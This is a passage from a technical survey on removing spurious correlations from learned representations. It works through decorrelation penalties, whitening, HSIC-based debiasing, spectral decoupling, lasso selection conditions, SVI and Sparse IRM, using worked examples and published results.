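Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a penalty called DeCov. Their target was overfitting, where a network does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. In a batch of N examples, the covariance of activations hᵢ and hⱼ, with means μᵢ and μⱼ, is

Cᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (hᵢⁿ − μᵢ)(hⱼⁿ − μⱼ),

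and the penalty is

L_DeCov = ½(‖C‖² − ‖diag(C)‖²),

where ‖C‖² is the sum of all squared entries of C and the second term removes the variances on the diagonal. What remains is the squared covariance of every pair of units.

For the units a and b, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. Halving both activations reduces it to 0.04, and the next layer can undo this by doubling its weights. Cogswell and colleagues note that setting all the weights to zero minimises the penalty, and the mixed units also bring it to zero. So when core and spurious features are correlated in the data, the DeCov penalty is lower for units that mix them than for units that keep them apart. Pure units would avoid the penalty only if the features were already uncorrelated, in which case there would be no spurious correlation to remove.

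One of their experiments does include a spurious correlation. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name both. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test data the digits were independent. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs. Dropout, a common method, switches off random units during training.

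| | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 97.94 | 96.75 |
| Dropout | 98.45 | 97.39 |
| DeCov | 98.74 | 97.99 |

DeCov raised accuracy by 1.24 points on the right digit, where the bias was stronger, and by 0.80 on the left. But it also raised accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no added spurious correlation, so reducing ordinary overfitting accounts for much of its benefit. Only the extra 0.44 points on the right digit suggest an effect on the bias, though the right digit also had more room to improve.

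When Cogswell and colleagues applied DeCov while fine-tuning networks that others had trained with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

The penalty is even weaker when features are rarely active. Two identical binary features that are present in half of all inputs have a covariance of 0.25 and add 0.0625 to the penalty. If both are present in the same 1% of inputs, they are still perfectly correlated, but their covariance is about 0.01 and they add only 0.0001.

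### Whitening keeps every linear classifier

Whitening goes further than a penalty by transforming the representation z so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of zero:

z̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. If Σ is invertible, this map loses nothing. A linear classifier with weights w and constant c satisfies

wᵀz + c = (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀz̃ + (c + wᵀμ),

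so a classifier on the whitened representation can give the same output for every image. That includes the classifier that uses only the background.

In the animal example, the whitened units are ã = 1.49a − 0.75b and b̃ = 1.49b − 0.75a. The background can still be recovered as 0.45ã + 0.89b̃. Even b̃, the unit closest to the background, has a correlation of 0.45 with the species.

Whitening does change which classifier training reaches first. Starting from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its covariance with the label. Suppose the network represents shape as 0.1a and the background at full strength, as b. Their covariances with the label are 0.1 and 0.8, so the first step produces a score proportional to 0.01a + 0.8b, in which the background counts 80 times as much as the shape. After whitening, the first step points towards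 the least-squares solution, which is a alone because shape predicts the species perfectly here.

This result depends on how accurately the network detects the shape. Suppose the shape unit has the same scale as the background unit but is wrong in 20% of images, whatever the background. Without whitening, the first step gives the background 1.3 times the weight of the shape. Whitening raises this to 2.4 times, because the background is the better predictor in this example. Whitening corrects for differences in scale, but it can strengthen the spurious feature when that feature is the more accurate one.

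Whitening also changes how strongly regularisation penalises each score. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. The classifier needs a weight of 10 to obtain the score a from the faint unit 0.1a, so the penalty is 100, compared with 1 for the score b. After whitening, the sum of the squared weights equals the variance of the score, so the penalty is 1 for both.

In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to sentence embeddings, the vectors BERT-base uses to represent its input. They argue that whitening makes core and irrelevant features independent, so the irrelevant ones no longer affect the prediction. This requires each feature to have its own coordinates after whitening, but the animal example shows that whitening doesn't ensure this.

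Linear whitening also leaves nonlinear dependence in place. Kernel-Whitening therefore describes each input x by its similarity to a set S of reference examples:

φ(x) = G_(x,S) G_S^(−1/2).

Here G_(x,S) lists the similarities between x and the references, and G_S holds the similarities among the references. The similarity falls as the distance between two embeddings grows. The method then reweights the examples, learning weights that reduce the remaining covariances.

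The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the datasets that Dou and colleagues used for DePro. Both whitened versions keep 384 coordinates.

| | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.1 |
| Linear whitening | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 |

Linear whitening achieves 9.3 of the 9.8 points gained on HANS. This is consistent with the argument about invertible maps, because the whitening keeps only 384 of the 768 coordinates in BERT's embedding and so can't be inverted. The gains could come from discarding directions, from changing the course of training, or from both.

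Kernel-Whitening did less well on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases when the two sentences share most of their words. BERT-base correctly classified 96.9% of the paraphrases and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. Kernel-Whitening with 384 coordinates scored 72.7% and 43.2%, so the average of the two rose only from about 53% to 58%. Much of the change came from labelling fewer pairs of either kind as paraphrases.

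Whitening inside a deep network can also harm ordinary accuracy. In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) found that whitening alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.59% to 81.40%. Their full method, which hides the pixels with the least influence on the loss and trains the network to keep its prediction, reached 95.12%. Changing the strength of the decorrelation penalty a hundredfold changed the full method's accuracy by only 0.15 points. None of these results measures reliance on a spurious feature.

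### Independence from a biased network: HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. For two random vectors U and V, it is

HSIC(U, V) = ‖C_UV‖²,

where C_UV contains the covariances between nonlinear transformations of U and V. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero exactly when U and V are independent. One estimate from m examples is

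tr(K̃L̃ᵀ)/(m − 1)²,

where K̃ and L̃ are centred tables of the similarities between examples, one computed from U and the other from V. HSIC is large when the same pairs of images are similar in both tables.

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, used HSIC to compare two networks instead of the units within one. Their method, ReBias, trains the main network f alongside a network g whose design restricts it to the spurious feature. If that feature is colour, for example, g can use filters one pixel wide, which can't detect shapes. The objective is

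min_f { L(f) + λ max_g [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)] },

where L is the classification loss. The network g learns to predict the label while staying as dependent on f as possible, and f learns to predict the label while becoming independent of g. Nobody has to label the spurious feature, but someone must know enough about it to design g.

Full independence is the wrong target when the features are correlated. In the animal data, a perfect shape classifier agrees with the background on 90 of the 100 images, so it isn't independent of a background classifier. If HSIC used only linear transformations, its penalty would be 0.64 for the perfect classifier and zero for the score a − 0.8b. That score classifies every image correctly but uses the background in reverse, giving a cow 0.2 on grass and 1.8 on sand. Bahng and colleagues don't demand full independence, since they use HSIC as one term in the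 loss. They also mention earlier fairness work that requires independence only among examples with the same label, a condition that the perfect shape classifier meets.

ReBias was tested on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit in training but was random in the test. When the colour matched in 99.7% of the training images, ReBias raised accuracy from 33.4% to 64.2%. At 99.9% it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 22.7%, but at 99% it lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.1% to 88.1%. The gains on more realistic data were smaller. With a g that saw only small patches of each photograph, accuracy on a test that balanced textures across classes rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. With a g that couldn't follow movement between frames, accuracy on videos of mime artists rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

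### Gradient starvation and spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) attributes the neglect of core features to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Under this loss, examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little gradient. This is why the push towards shape fell from 50 to 18 in the cow and camel data when the network used the background.

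Pezeshki and colleagues make this precise for very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. Their features are the principal directions of a matrix of gradients, so they need not match anything as recognisable as grass. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i and zⱼ the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

so that making i stronger weakens the response to j. They prove that this happens with two classes and two weakly coupled features, where the stronger starves the weaker.

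Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs ŷᵢ:

L = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ².

For a linear model with centred features, this is the same as weight decay after whitening, since both penalise the variance of the score.

Suppose the score for the animals is γa + sb. It favours the correct species by γ + s on the ordinary images and by γ − s on the exceptions. The penalised loss is lowest when both equal m, where 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. With λ = 0.1, m is about 1.63, so γ = 1.63 and s = 0, which removes the background from the score. Without the penalty, the best s stayed above 1.1 for every finite γ.

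This calculation relies on shape predicting the label perfectly, but in Colored MNIST, the dataset that Pezeshki and colleagues used, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test set. Spectral decoupling doesn't need to know which training set each image came from, whereas invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, does.

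| | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network, but was less confident in its answers. They conclude that it also learned the shapes, and that the shapes outweighed the colour when both were present.

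Minimising the penalised loss would not by itself produce this result. Colour is right for about 85% of the training images and shape for 75%, so when they disagree, the label matches the colour about 65% of the time. Penalising squared outputs shrinks the optimal output but doesn't change its sign. A network that fully minimised the loss would therefore still follow the colour and have a training accuracy of about 85%, not 70%. The result must depend on how training proceeds and on the tuning, for which every method in the comparison had access to the test set. Pezeshki and colleagues accordingly present the experiment as a probe of which features a network learns.

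On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to concentrate on the worst group, reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy. The experiment used a variant of spectral decoupling that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero. That value and the penalty strength were tuned separately for each class, which made four settings in total.

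Spectral decoupling assumes that the neglected feature is worth learning. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also protect a network, if the strong feature is the core one and the weak features would only cause overfitting. This probably applies to the complex watermarks of Marty and colleagues.

### Saliency-guided decorrelation

Strong cues also suppress weak ones in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the salience of features affects how agents generalise their goals. Its model predicts two effects known from animal conditioning, both of which resemble gradient starvation. In blocking, a cue learned earlier prevents the learning of a new one, and in overshadowing, the more noticeable of two cues dominates. The paper also cites evidence that much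 longer training might make salience less important.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, address the problem for agents that learn from images. If heavy objects usually lie lower than light ones in training, a robot may set its grip by height instead of weight. Despite its name, their method reweights examples and puts no penalty on hidden units. It uses the same random Fourier features as StableNet but concentrates on features that change between training environments. A classifier learns to tell the environments apart, and the derivative of its output with respect to each feature gives a saliency Mᵢ. The method turns the saliencies into shares pᵢ = e^Mᵢ / Σⱼ e^Mⱼ and chooses example weights w that minimise

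Σ pᵢpⱼ ‖Σ̂ᵢⱼ(w)‖²,

where Σ̂ᵢⱼ(w) is the weighted covariance between the transformed versions of features i and j.

The stated aim is to separate the changing features from the others, but multiplying the two shares gives a larger factor to pairs in which both features change. With shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, a pair of changing features gets a factor of 0.20, and a pair with only one changing feature gets 0.045. Height and weight would get the larger factor only if both varied between environments. Huang and colleagues report better generalisation than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, both when the background changed and when the robot changed. The method needs training data from environments that differ in the relevant features, because the classifier can't find those features otherwise.

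*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses saliency to mask the pixels that have little influence on an agent's estimate of future reward, but doesn't decorrelate features. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, decorrelate one feature at a time. In each training batch, their method picks a feature with probability proportional to its current importance to the network, then weights the examples to make that feature independent of the rest. Their main aim is to measure feature importance more accurately, and they note that decorrelating all features at once is often computationally infeasible. The user sets a minimum effective sample size to limit how much data the weighting can waste, but a higher minimum leaves more correlation in place.

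## When does decorrelation depend on the core features being few?

Decorrelation works for any number of core features if the sample weights are exact and the data is unlimited. With limited data, the learned sample weights leave some correlation between core and spurious features, and requiring a minimum effective sample size leaves more. The regression can then assign nonzero coefficients to the spurious features. One remedy is to add a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for each feature the model uses, in the hope that the model will use only the core features. This works better when the label depends on few core features, although the correlations between features also matter.

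### The features to keep

The features to keep form the minimal stable variable set S, the smallest set for which E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]. In the animal data, S contains only the shape. The set is unique if every combination of feature values can occur. If all 100 photographs instead showed the usual background, either the shape or the background alone would satisfy the definition, and we couldn't tell from the data which one to keep.

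Leaving out a core feature also does harm, because a spurious feature can take its place, as the pool did for the missing squared term in the house-price example. A sparsity penalty therefore has to keep every feature in S and remove all the others. S can be large, because the definition doesn't limit the number of core features.

### When an L1 penalty selects them

The best-known sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso and minimises

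Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the remaining features are exactly those in the true linear model. For features with a mean of zero, the condition is

|C_VS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| ≤ 1 − η

for every spurious feature. C_SS contains the covariances among the core features, and C_VS contains the covariances between spurious and core features. The term sign(β_S) lists the signs of the core coefficients as +1 or −1, and η is a positive safety margin.

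The product C_VS C_SS⁻¹ gives the coefficients from regressing each spurious feature on the core features. The condition holds for a spurious feature if, after we reverse the sign of each coefficient whose core feature lowers the label, its coefficients add up to a number strictly between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the core features must not represent a spurious feature too well.

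If the condition holds, the probability that the lasso finds the right features with the right signs approaches 1 as the dataset grows. For this, the penalty strength λ has to grow faster than the square root of the number of examples but more slowly than the number itself. If the total exceeds 1 for even one spurious feature, the probability doesn't approach 1, whatever λ is.

Zhao and Yu illustrate this with two independent core features, x₁ and x₂, and an irrelevant third feature,

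x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is independent noise. When the label was 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the two coefficients of ⅔ added up to 4/3 and the condition failed. With 1,000 examples, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it. When the label was −2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the two coefficients cancelled, and a suitable penalty excluded x₃. The correlations between the features were the same both times.

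The lasso selects spurious features here because its penalty shrinks the core coefficients, which leaves part of the label unexplained. Giving weight to a spurious feature that correlates strongly enough with the unexplained part then reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

The condition also matters for small datasets. Zhao and Yu generated 100 datasets, each with 100 examples and 32 correlated features, five of them core. The condition held for 33 of the datasets. For each dataset, they drew new noise 1,000 times and checked each time whether any value of λ selected the right features. Success was almost certain when the total was below 0.8 and rare when it was above 1.3.

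*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to a linear model that leaves out part of the true relationship. In Theorem 3.1, the label is a linear function of the core features plus a nonlinear term g(S) and noise. The features and g(S) must be bounded, and g(S) must be uncorrelated with the linear part. The probability of selecting exactly the core features again approaches 1 under the same condition as before.

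Under this theorem, the weights only have to reduce the covariances in C_VS until the total falls below 1 for each spurious feature, rather than make the features independent. But the theorem is about unweighted data, so it motivates combining the penalty with learned weights but doesn't guarantee the result.

### How the tolerance falls as core features multiply

The following example is not from either paper. Suppose the label is the sum of k independent core features, each with a variance of 1, and one spurious feature, also with a variance of 1, has a correlation of ρ with the label. The label's standard deviation is √k, so its covariance with the spurious feature is ρ√k. The core features are independent and all have positive signs, so ρ√k is also the total in the selection condition. The penalty therefore selects the core features correctly only if

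ρ < 1/√k.

Each core feature has a correlation of 1/√k with the label. So the condition requires the spurious feature to be a weaker predictor than any single core feature, even though the core features together predict the label perfectly.

A strong enough penalty sets every coefficient to zero. As the penalty weakens, the first feature to enter the model is the one with the largest covariance with the label. With 25 core features and ρ = 0.3, which is above this limit, the spurious feature has a covariance of 1.5 and each core feature has a covariance of 1, so the spurious feature enters first.

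It also stays in the model. Let μ be the strength of the penalty when the loss is half the average squared error. Once the core features have entered, the spurious feature has a coefficient of

μ(ρ√k − 1)/(1 − ρ²),

which reaches zero only when the penalty does. At μ = 0.1 it is 0.055, and each core feature has a coefficient of about 0.90 instead of 1. A weak penalty therefore does little harm in this example, but no penalty gives the right selection.

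A higher tolerance also saves data. Suppose the spurious feature starts with a correlation of 0.8, like the background in the animal example, and reweighting lowers it to ρ′. For two balanced binary features, the remaining share of the effective sample size is

1 / (1 + (0.8 − ρ′)²/0.36).

The label in this example is binary only when k = 1, so the last column of the table is a rough guide.

| Core features | Correlation must be below | Effective sample size left at that correlation |
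|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% (no reweighting needed) |
| 4 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 42% |
| Any number, with full decorrelation | – | 36% |

The sparsity penalty replaces most of the reweighting when there are four core features, but very little of it when there are 100.

Given enough data, ordinary regression without a penalty would give the spurious feature a coefficient of zero in this example. Adding a penalty can therefore make the model worse, as it did in the first simulation of Yu and colleagues' later paper on averaging weights. The lasso's average prediction error there was 0.494 with 1,000 examples and 0.472 with 15,000, about 0.1 higher than that of ordinary regression both times. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, fell in between, at 0.445 and 0.432. It also shrinks the core coefficients, and in the example above it gives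 the spurious feature a positive coefficient whenever ρ is above zero.

### What correlation between features changes

Zhao and Yu also give a limit that doesn't require independent core features. With k core features, the condition always holds if the correlation between any two features is smaller in size than 1/(2k − 1) by some fixed proportion. The limit is 0.14 for four core features, 0.02 for 25 and 0.005 for 100. They point out that it soon becomes too small to meet in practice as k grows.

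They also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds when all the core coefficients are positive. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 matrices that satisfied the condition.

| Share of features that are core | 16 features | 32 features | 64 features | 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 93.7 | 83.1 | 68.6 | 43.0 |
| One in four | 44.9 | 22.3 | 4.3 | under 1 |
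| One in two | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

Real features are not random, and some patterns of correlation make the condition much easier to meet. If the features form a sequence and their correlation falls by a constant factor with each step along it, the condition holds for any number of core features. If they form separate blocks with no correlation between blocks, the condition only needs to hold within each block. A dataset can then have hundreds of core features, as long as each block has few of them or has a favourable pattern of correlation.

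Correlation among the core features can raise or lower the tolerance. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of core features with coefficients βⱼ, and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label. The selection condition then becomes

ρ < sd(Y) / Σ |βⱼ|,

where sd(Y) is the label's standard deviation. With five independent core features and equal coefficients, the limit is 0.45. If every pair of core features has a correlation of 0.9, their contributions reinforce each other, the label varies more, and the limit rises to 0.96. If some of the coefficients are negative, the contributions partly cancel. With coefficients of 1/3, −2/3, 1, −1/3 and 2/3, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the limit from 0.48 to 0.35.

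### Reweighting and selecting in turns: SVI

Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), the method of Yu, Cui and colleagues, combines reweighting with feature selection. It selects features with stochastic gates instead of an L1 penalty. Each feature d is multiplied by a random number

m_d = max{0, min{1, μ_d + ε_d}},

where ε_d is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. Training adjusts μ_d. When μ_d is zero, the gate is open half the time, and when μ_d is 2σ, it is open about 98% of the time. The penalty is the expected number of open gates, Σ Φ(μ_d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

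This penalty approximates a count of the features in use, so it doesn't directly shrink the coefficients of the features it keeps. Zhao and Yu had suggested that a penalty closer to a count could select the right features under weaker conditions, but warned that it would be harder to optimise because it can have local minima. Theorem 3.1 is about the L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly describe SVI's gates.

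SVI begins as DWR does, by learning example weights that reduce the covariance of every pair of features. It then trains the gates and a prediction model on the weighted data. The value of μ_d, kept between 0 and 1, serves as an estimate of the probability that feature d is a core feature. In the next round, SVI multiplies the covariance of features i and j by

A_ij = 1 − μᵢμⱼ

before squaring it, so it no longer tries as hard to decorrelate two features that both look like core features. After several rounds, it keeps the features whose μ_d exceeds a threshold and trains a new model on them.

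If two features both have values of 0.9, the factor A_ij is 0.19, and after squaring, their covariance counts for 3.6% of its original weight. If one feature has a value of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the covariance still counts for 83%. SVI can therefore leave an animal's ears and tail correlated while it separates both from the grass.

The loop can also preserve a mistake. If a spurious feature gets a value of 0.9 in the first round, SVI mostly stops decorrelating it from the core features. Yu, Cui and colleagues have no proof that the loop converges, but in their experiments the coefficients of the spurious features approached zero over successive rounds.

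The researchers tested SVI on synthetic data with ten features, five of them core. The label was a linear function of the core features plus the product of three of them, and the models were linear. To create a spurious correlation, they were more likely to keep examples in which one non-core feature was close to the label's noise-free value. At a bias rate of 2.5, a gap of 0.2 between the two values reduced the chance of keeping an example to 40%, and a gap of 1 reduced it to 1%. The test environments had different bias rates, and some reversed the correlation. The table gives the average prediction error across them.

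| Method | 1,000 examples | 1,500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| Gates alone | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.471 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.421 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.433 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.380 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 examples, gates alone and reweighting alone (DWR) both did worse than ordinary least squares, but SVI, which combines them, did better. Most of SVI's improvement over DWR came from the first round, which reduced the error by 0.212. The remaining rounds reduced it by only another 0.018. In its worst test environment, SVI had an error of 0.415, compared with 0.572 for least squares.

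These data favour SVI over DWR and SRDO. Every pair of core features had a correlation of 0.9, so decorrelating all the features reduced DWR's effective sample size to as little as a tenth of the dataset. The five other features had correlations of only 0.1 with each other before the selection. However, the core coefficients were the mixed-sign ones from the last example, for which correlation makes L1 selection harder. Half the features were core, and the published tests don't vary that share, so they show that combining the two steps helps, but not how the benefit depends on the number of core features.

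For nonlinear data, Yu, Cui and colleagues replaced DWR with SRDO and ran only one round, because SRDO can't easily use the feedback from the gates. A neural network generated the labels and a smaller one learned to predict them. With 25,000 examples and a bias rate of 2.0, the error was 0.249 for an ordinary network, 0.231 for SRDO, 0.176 for gates alone and 0.126 for SVI. At a bias rate of 2.2, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.498 and SRDO's to 0.469, while SVI's stayed at 0.126. Gates alone did better than standard training here, unlike in the linear test.

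On real data, the researchers ran a house-price test like that of Shen and colleagues, training on the oldest houses and testing on five later building periods. SVI had the lowest error in four of the five, and its advantage was clearest in the last three. They also predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, training on white women and testing on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods differed little on the four groups of women. All the methods did worse on the five groups of men, but SVI lost the least accuracy. Nobody knows the true core features in these datasets, so the results can't show whether SVI selected them.

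SVI did less well in later tests by Yu and colleagues. When the spurious features were also strongly correlated with each other, SVI's error with 1,000 examples and a bias rate of 2.5 was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares. With 2,000 examples, SVI's error fell to 0.458, while the error for least squares remained 0.602. In a separate test with weakly correlated spurious features and 15,000 examples, SVI's error was 0.409, compared with 0.382 for least squares. Averaging ten sets of weights lowered SVI's error in that test to 0.340. The loop may have preserved early mistakes in the runs that went badly, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. SVI is slower than averaging because each round has to wait for the previous one.

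### Sparsity and invariant risk minimisation

Sparsity can also help methods that don't reweight examples. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses training data from several environments, such as different farms or hospitals. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

In Colored MNIST, the two training sets are the environments. Colour matches 90% of the labels in one and 80% in the other. Under the usual classification loss, the best score for colour alone is log 9 (2.20) in the first and log 4 (1.39) in the second, so no single score is best in both. Shape matches 75% of the labels in each environment, so its best score is log 3 (1.10) in both, and a classifier based on shape meets IRM's requirement.

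In practice, IRM minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + λJ,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and J measures how far the network is from the requirement. In the original version, IRMv1, J is the sum over environments of the squared gradient of Rₑ with respect to the classifier's weights. Each gradient is zero if the classifier is already optimal in its environment. A variant called REx uses the variance of the losses between environments instead.

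*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows why this penalty fails in large networks. It considers a linear model with squared loss and adds many random features to the core and spurious ones, to represent the capacity of a large network. If there are more features than training examples, the model can fit every example exactly. Each Rₑ is then zero, and so are the gradients and the variance between environments. The penalty is therefore zero whether the model has found the core features or memorised the data. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero loss without using any core feature. Adding environments or changing their structure doesn't help as long as these features still outnumber the examples.

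The proposed remedy, Sparse IRM, limits the number of weights the network can use throughout training. Each weight in the representation has a mask that is either 0 or 1, and at most K masks can be 1. Because binary masks are hard to optimise, the method learns the probability that each mask is 1 and limits the sum of these probabilities to K.

An earlier method, MRM, trains the full network before removing weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that by then the network may already rely on spurious features, in which case pruning discards the weights that the core features need.

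For their linear model, they prove that when K equals the number of core features, those features give the lowest loss of any selection of at most K features, with high probability. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, and that logarithm only doubles from 1,000 features to a million. The informal argument for the method is that the limited network cannot use all the spurious and random features, which they assume far outnumber the core ones.

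The next table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are for Colored MNIST with 50,000 training images and hidden layers of 160 or 640 units. Colored Object has objects on coloured backgrounds, and CIFARMNIST combines photographs, which are the core feature, with handwritten digits. The results for both come from ResNet-18, an image network with more than ten million weights. The IRM methods use the IRMv1 penalty. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label reverses in every test set.

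| Method | Colored MNIST, 160 units | Colored MNIST, 640 units | Colored Object | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.2 | 22.6 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Sparse standard training | 20.2 | 23.5 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 68.5 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| MRM | 68.3 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Sparse IRM | 70.0 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| Standard training without the spurious feature | 72.9 | 74.5 | 87.9 | 83.7 |

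IRM became less accurate as the network grew, while Sparse IRM became more accurate. On Colored Object, Sparse IRM came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a network trained without the spurious feature.

Sparsity without the IRM penalty hardly helped. A network can detect colour with few weights, so limiting the weights doesn't by itself discourage it from using colour. The results suggest that the IRM penalty rules out colour, while the limit prevents the network from satisfying the penalty through memorisation. Sparse IRM therefore depends on environments in which the spurious correlation differs.

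Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the colour remained in the representation by training a new two-layer network to predict it from the activations, using images in which colour and label were unrelated. Its test accuracy was 89.2% for IRM, 83.4% for MRM and 50.0% for Sparse IRM, which is chance level. On CIFARMNIST, however, Sparse IRM was still 20 points behind the network trained without the digits, possibly because recognising the photographs takes more weights than the limit allows. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

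### When the core signal is spread over many features

Limiting the number of features can make a model use a spurious feature it would otherwise ignore. Suppose again that the label is the sum of 25 independent core features, and that the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and equal correlations with all the core features. Suppose also that we have unlimited data and can find the best model with at most K features. With K = 25, that model uses all the core features and ignores the spurious one. The best model still ignores the spurious feature with K = 19, but includes it with K = 18 or less, because it stands in for the core features that the limit excludes.

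Limiting the number of features tolerates more correlation here than the L1 penalty, which would tolerate only 0.2. But the limit, K, still has to be close to the true number of core features, which nobody knows in advance. Zhou and colleagues report that Sparse IRM wasn't sensitive to K, though their datasets have simple spurious features and a clear core signal. GRASP, a method for fine-tuning language models, makes the opposite assumption to theirs.

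Sparsity can also reduce ordinary accuracy. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a network with one hidden layer. In feature learning, the first-layer weights change a lot, and the trained network relies on a limited set of input directions. An L1 penalty on the second-layer weights has this effect, and so do very small initial weights. In lazy training, the first-layer weights barely change, and the network combines a very large number of nearly random features.

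The task was to learn a random function on a sphere in d dimensions. Petrini and colleagues calculated how quickly the error falls as the number of examples n grows. For a very smooth function, it falls as n^(−β), with

β = (2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1) for lazy training and β = ((d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1) for feature learning.

In five dimensions, the exponent is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 and 56, respectively. For rough functions, the error falls at the same rate with both methods.

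The difference arises because each hidden ReLU unit adds a kink to the network's output. A few units produce a function with a few sharp kinks, but many units with weights pointing in all directions can produce a smooth one. Even a constant function on a sphere is hard to reproduce with few units.

Images seem to have the same problem. Slightly stretching or bending a photograph changes many pixels but not the label, so a good classifier should vary smoothly under such changes. Petrini and colleagues trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged, on three standard image datasets. Lazy training gave lower test errors than feature learning, and its predictions were less sensitive to small deformations, relative to their sensitivity to random noise of the same size.

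Feature learning does better when the label does not depend on some directions of the input. For example, pixels in the corner of an image are often irrelevant to the label, and a network that learns features can stop responding to them. The core features are then few, and Petrini and colleagues cite several earlier proofs that feature learning has a large advantage in this case.

Petrini and colleagues' experiments contain no spurious features, so they show a general drawback of sparsity, not a failure to remove a spurious correlation. The results also don't directly apply to convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches and usually benefit from learning features. The researchers consider why they benefit an open question.

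*The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) measures how rarely features activate, not how many core features there are. Across several architectures and forms of regularisation, activations in the feature-extraction layers became sparser shortly before the test loss began to rise. The paper also finds that networks trained with a penalty that keeps activations dense can learn useful features without overfitting, even after excessive training. A penalty that makes activations sparser is a poor substitute for selecting core features, because it can make every feature activate less often without removing the spurious ones.

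## How can a known spurious feature be removed from a representation?

When we have labels for a spurious feature, such as whether each photograph shows grass or sand, erasure uses them to edit the representation without changing the examples or the loss. Most erasers are linear maps, so they depend on the spurious signal being concentrated.

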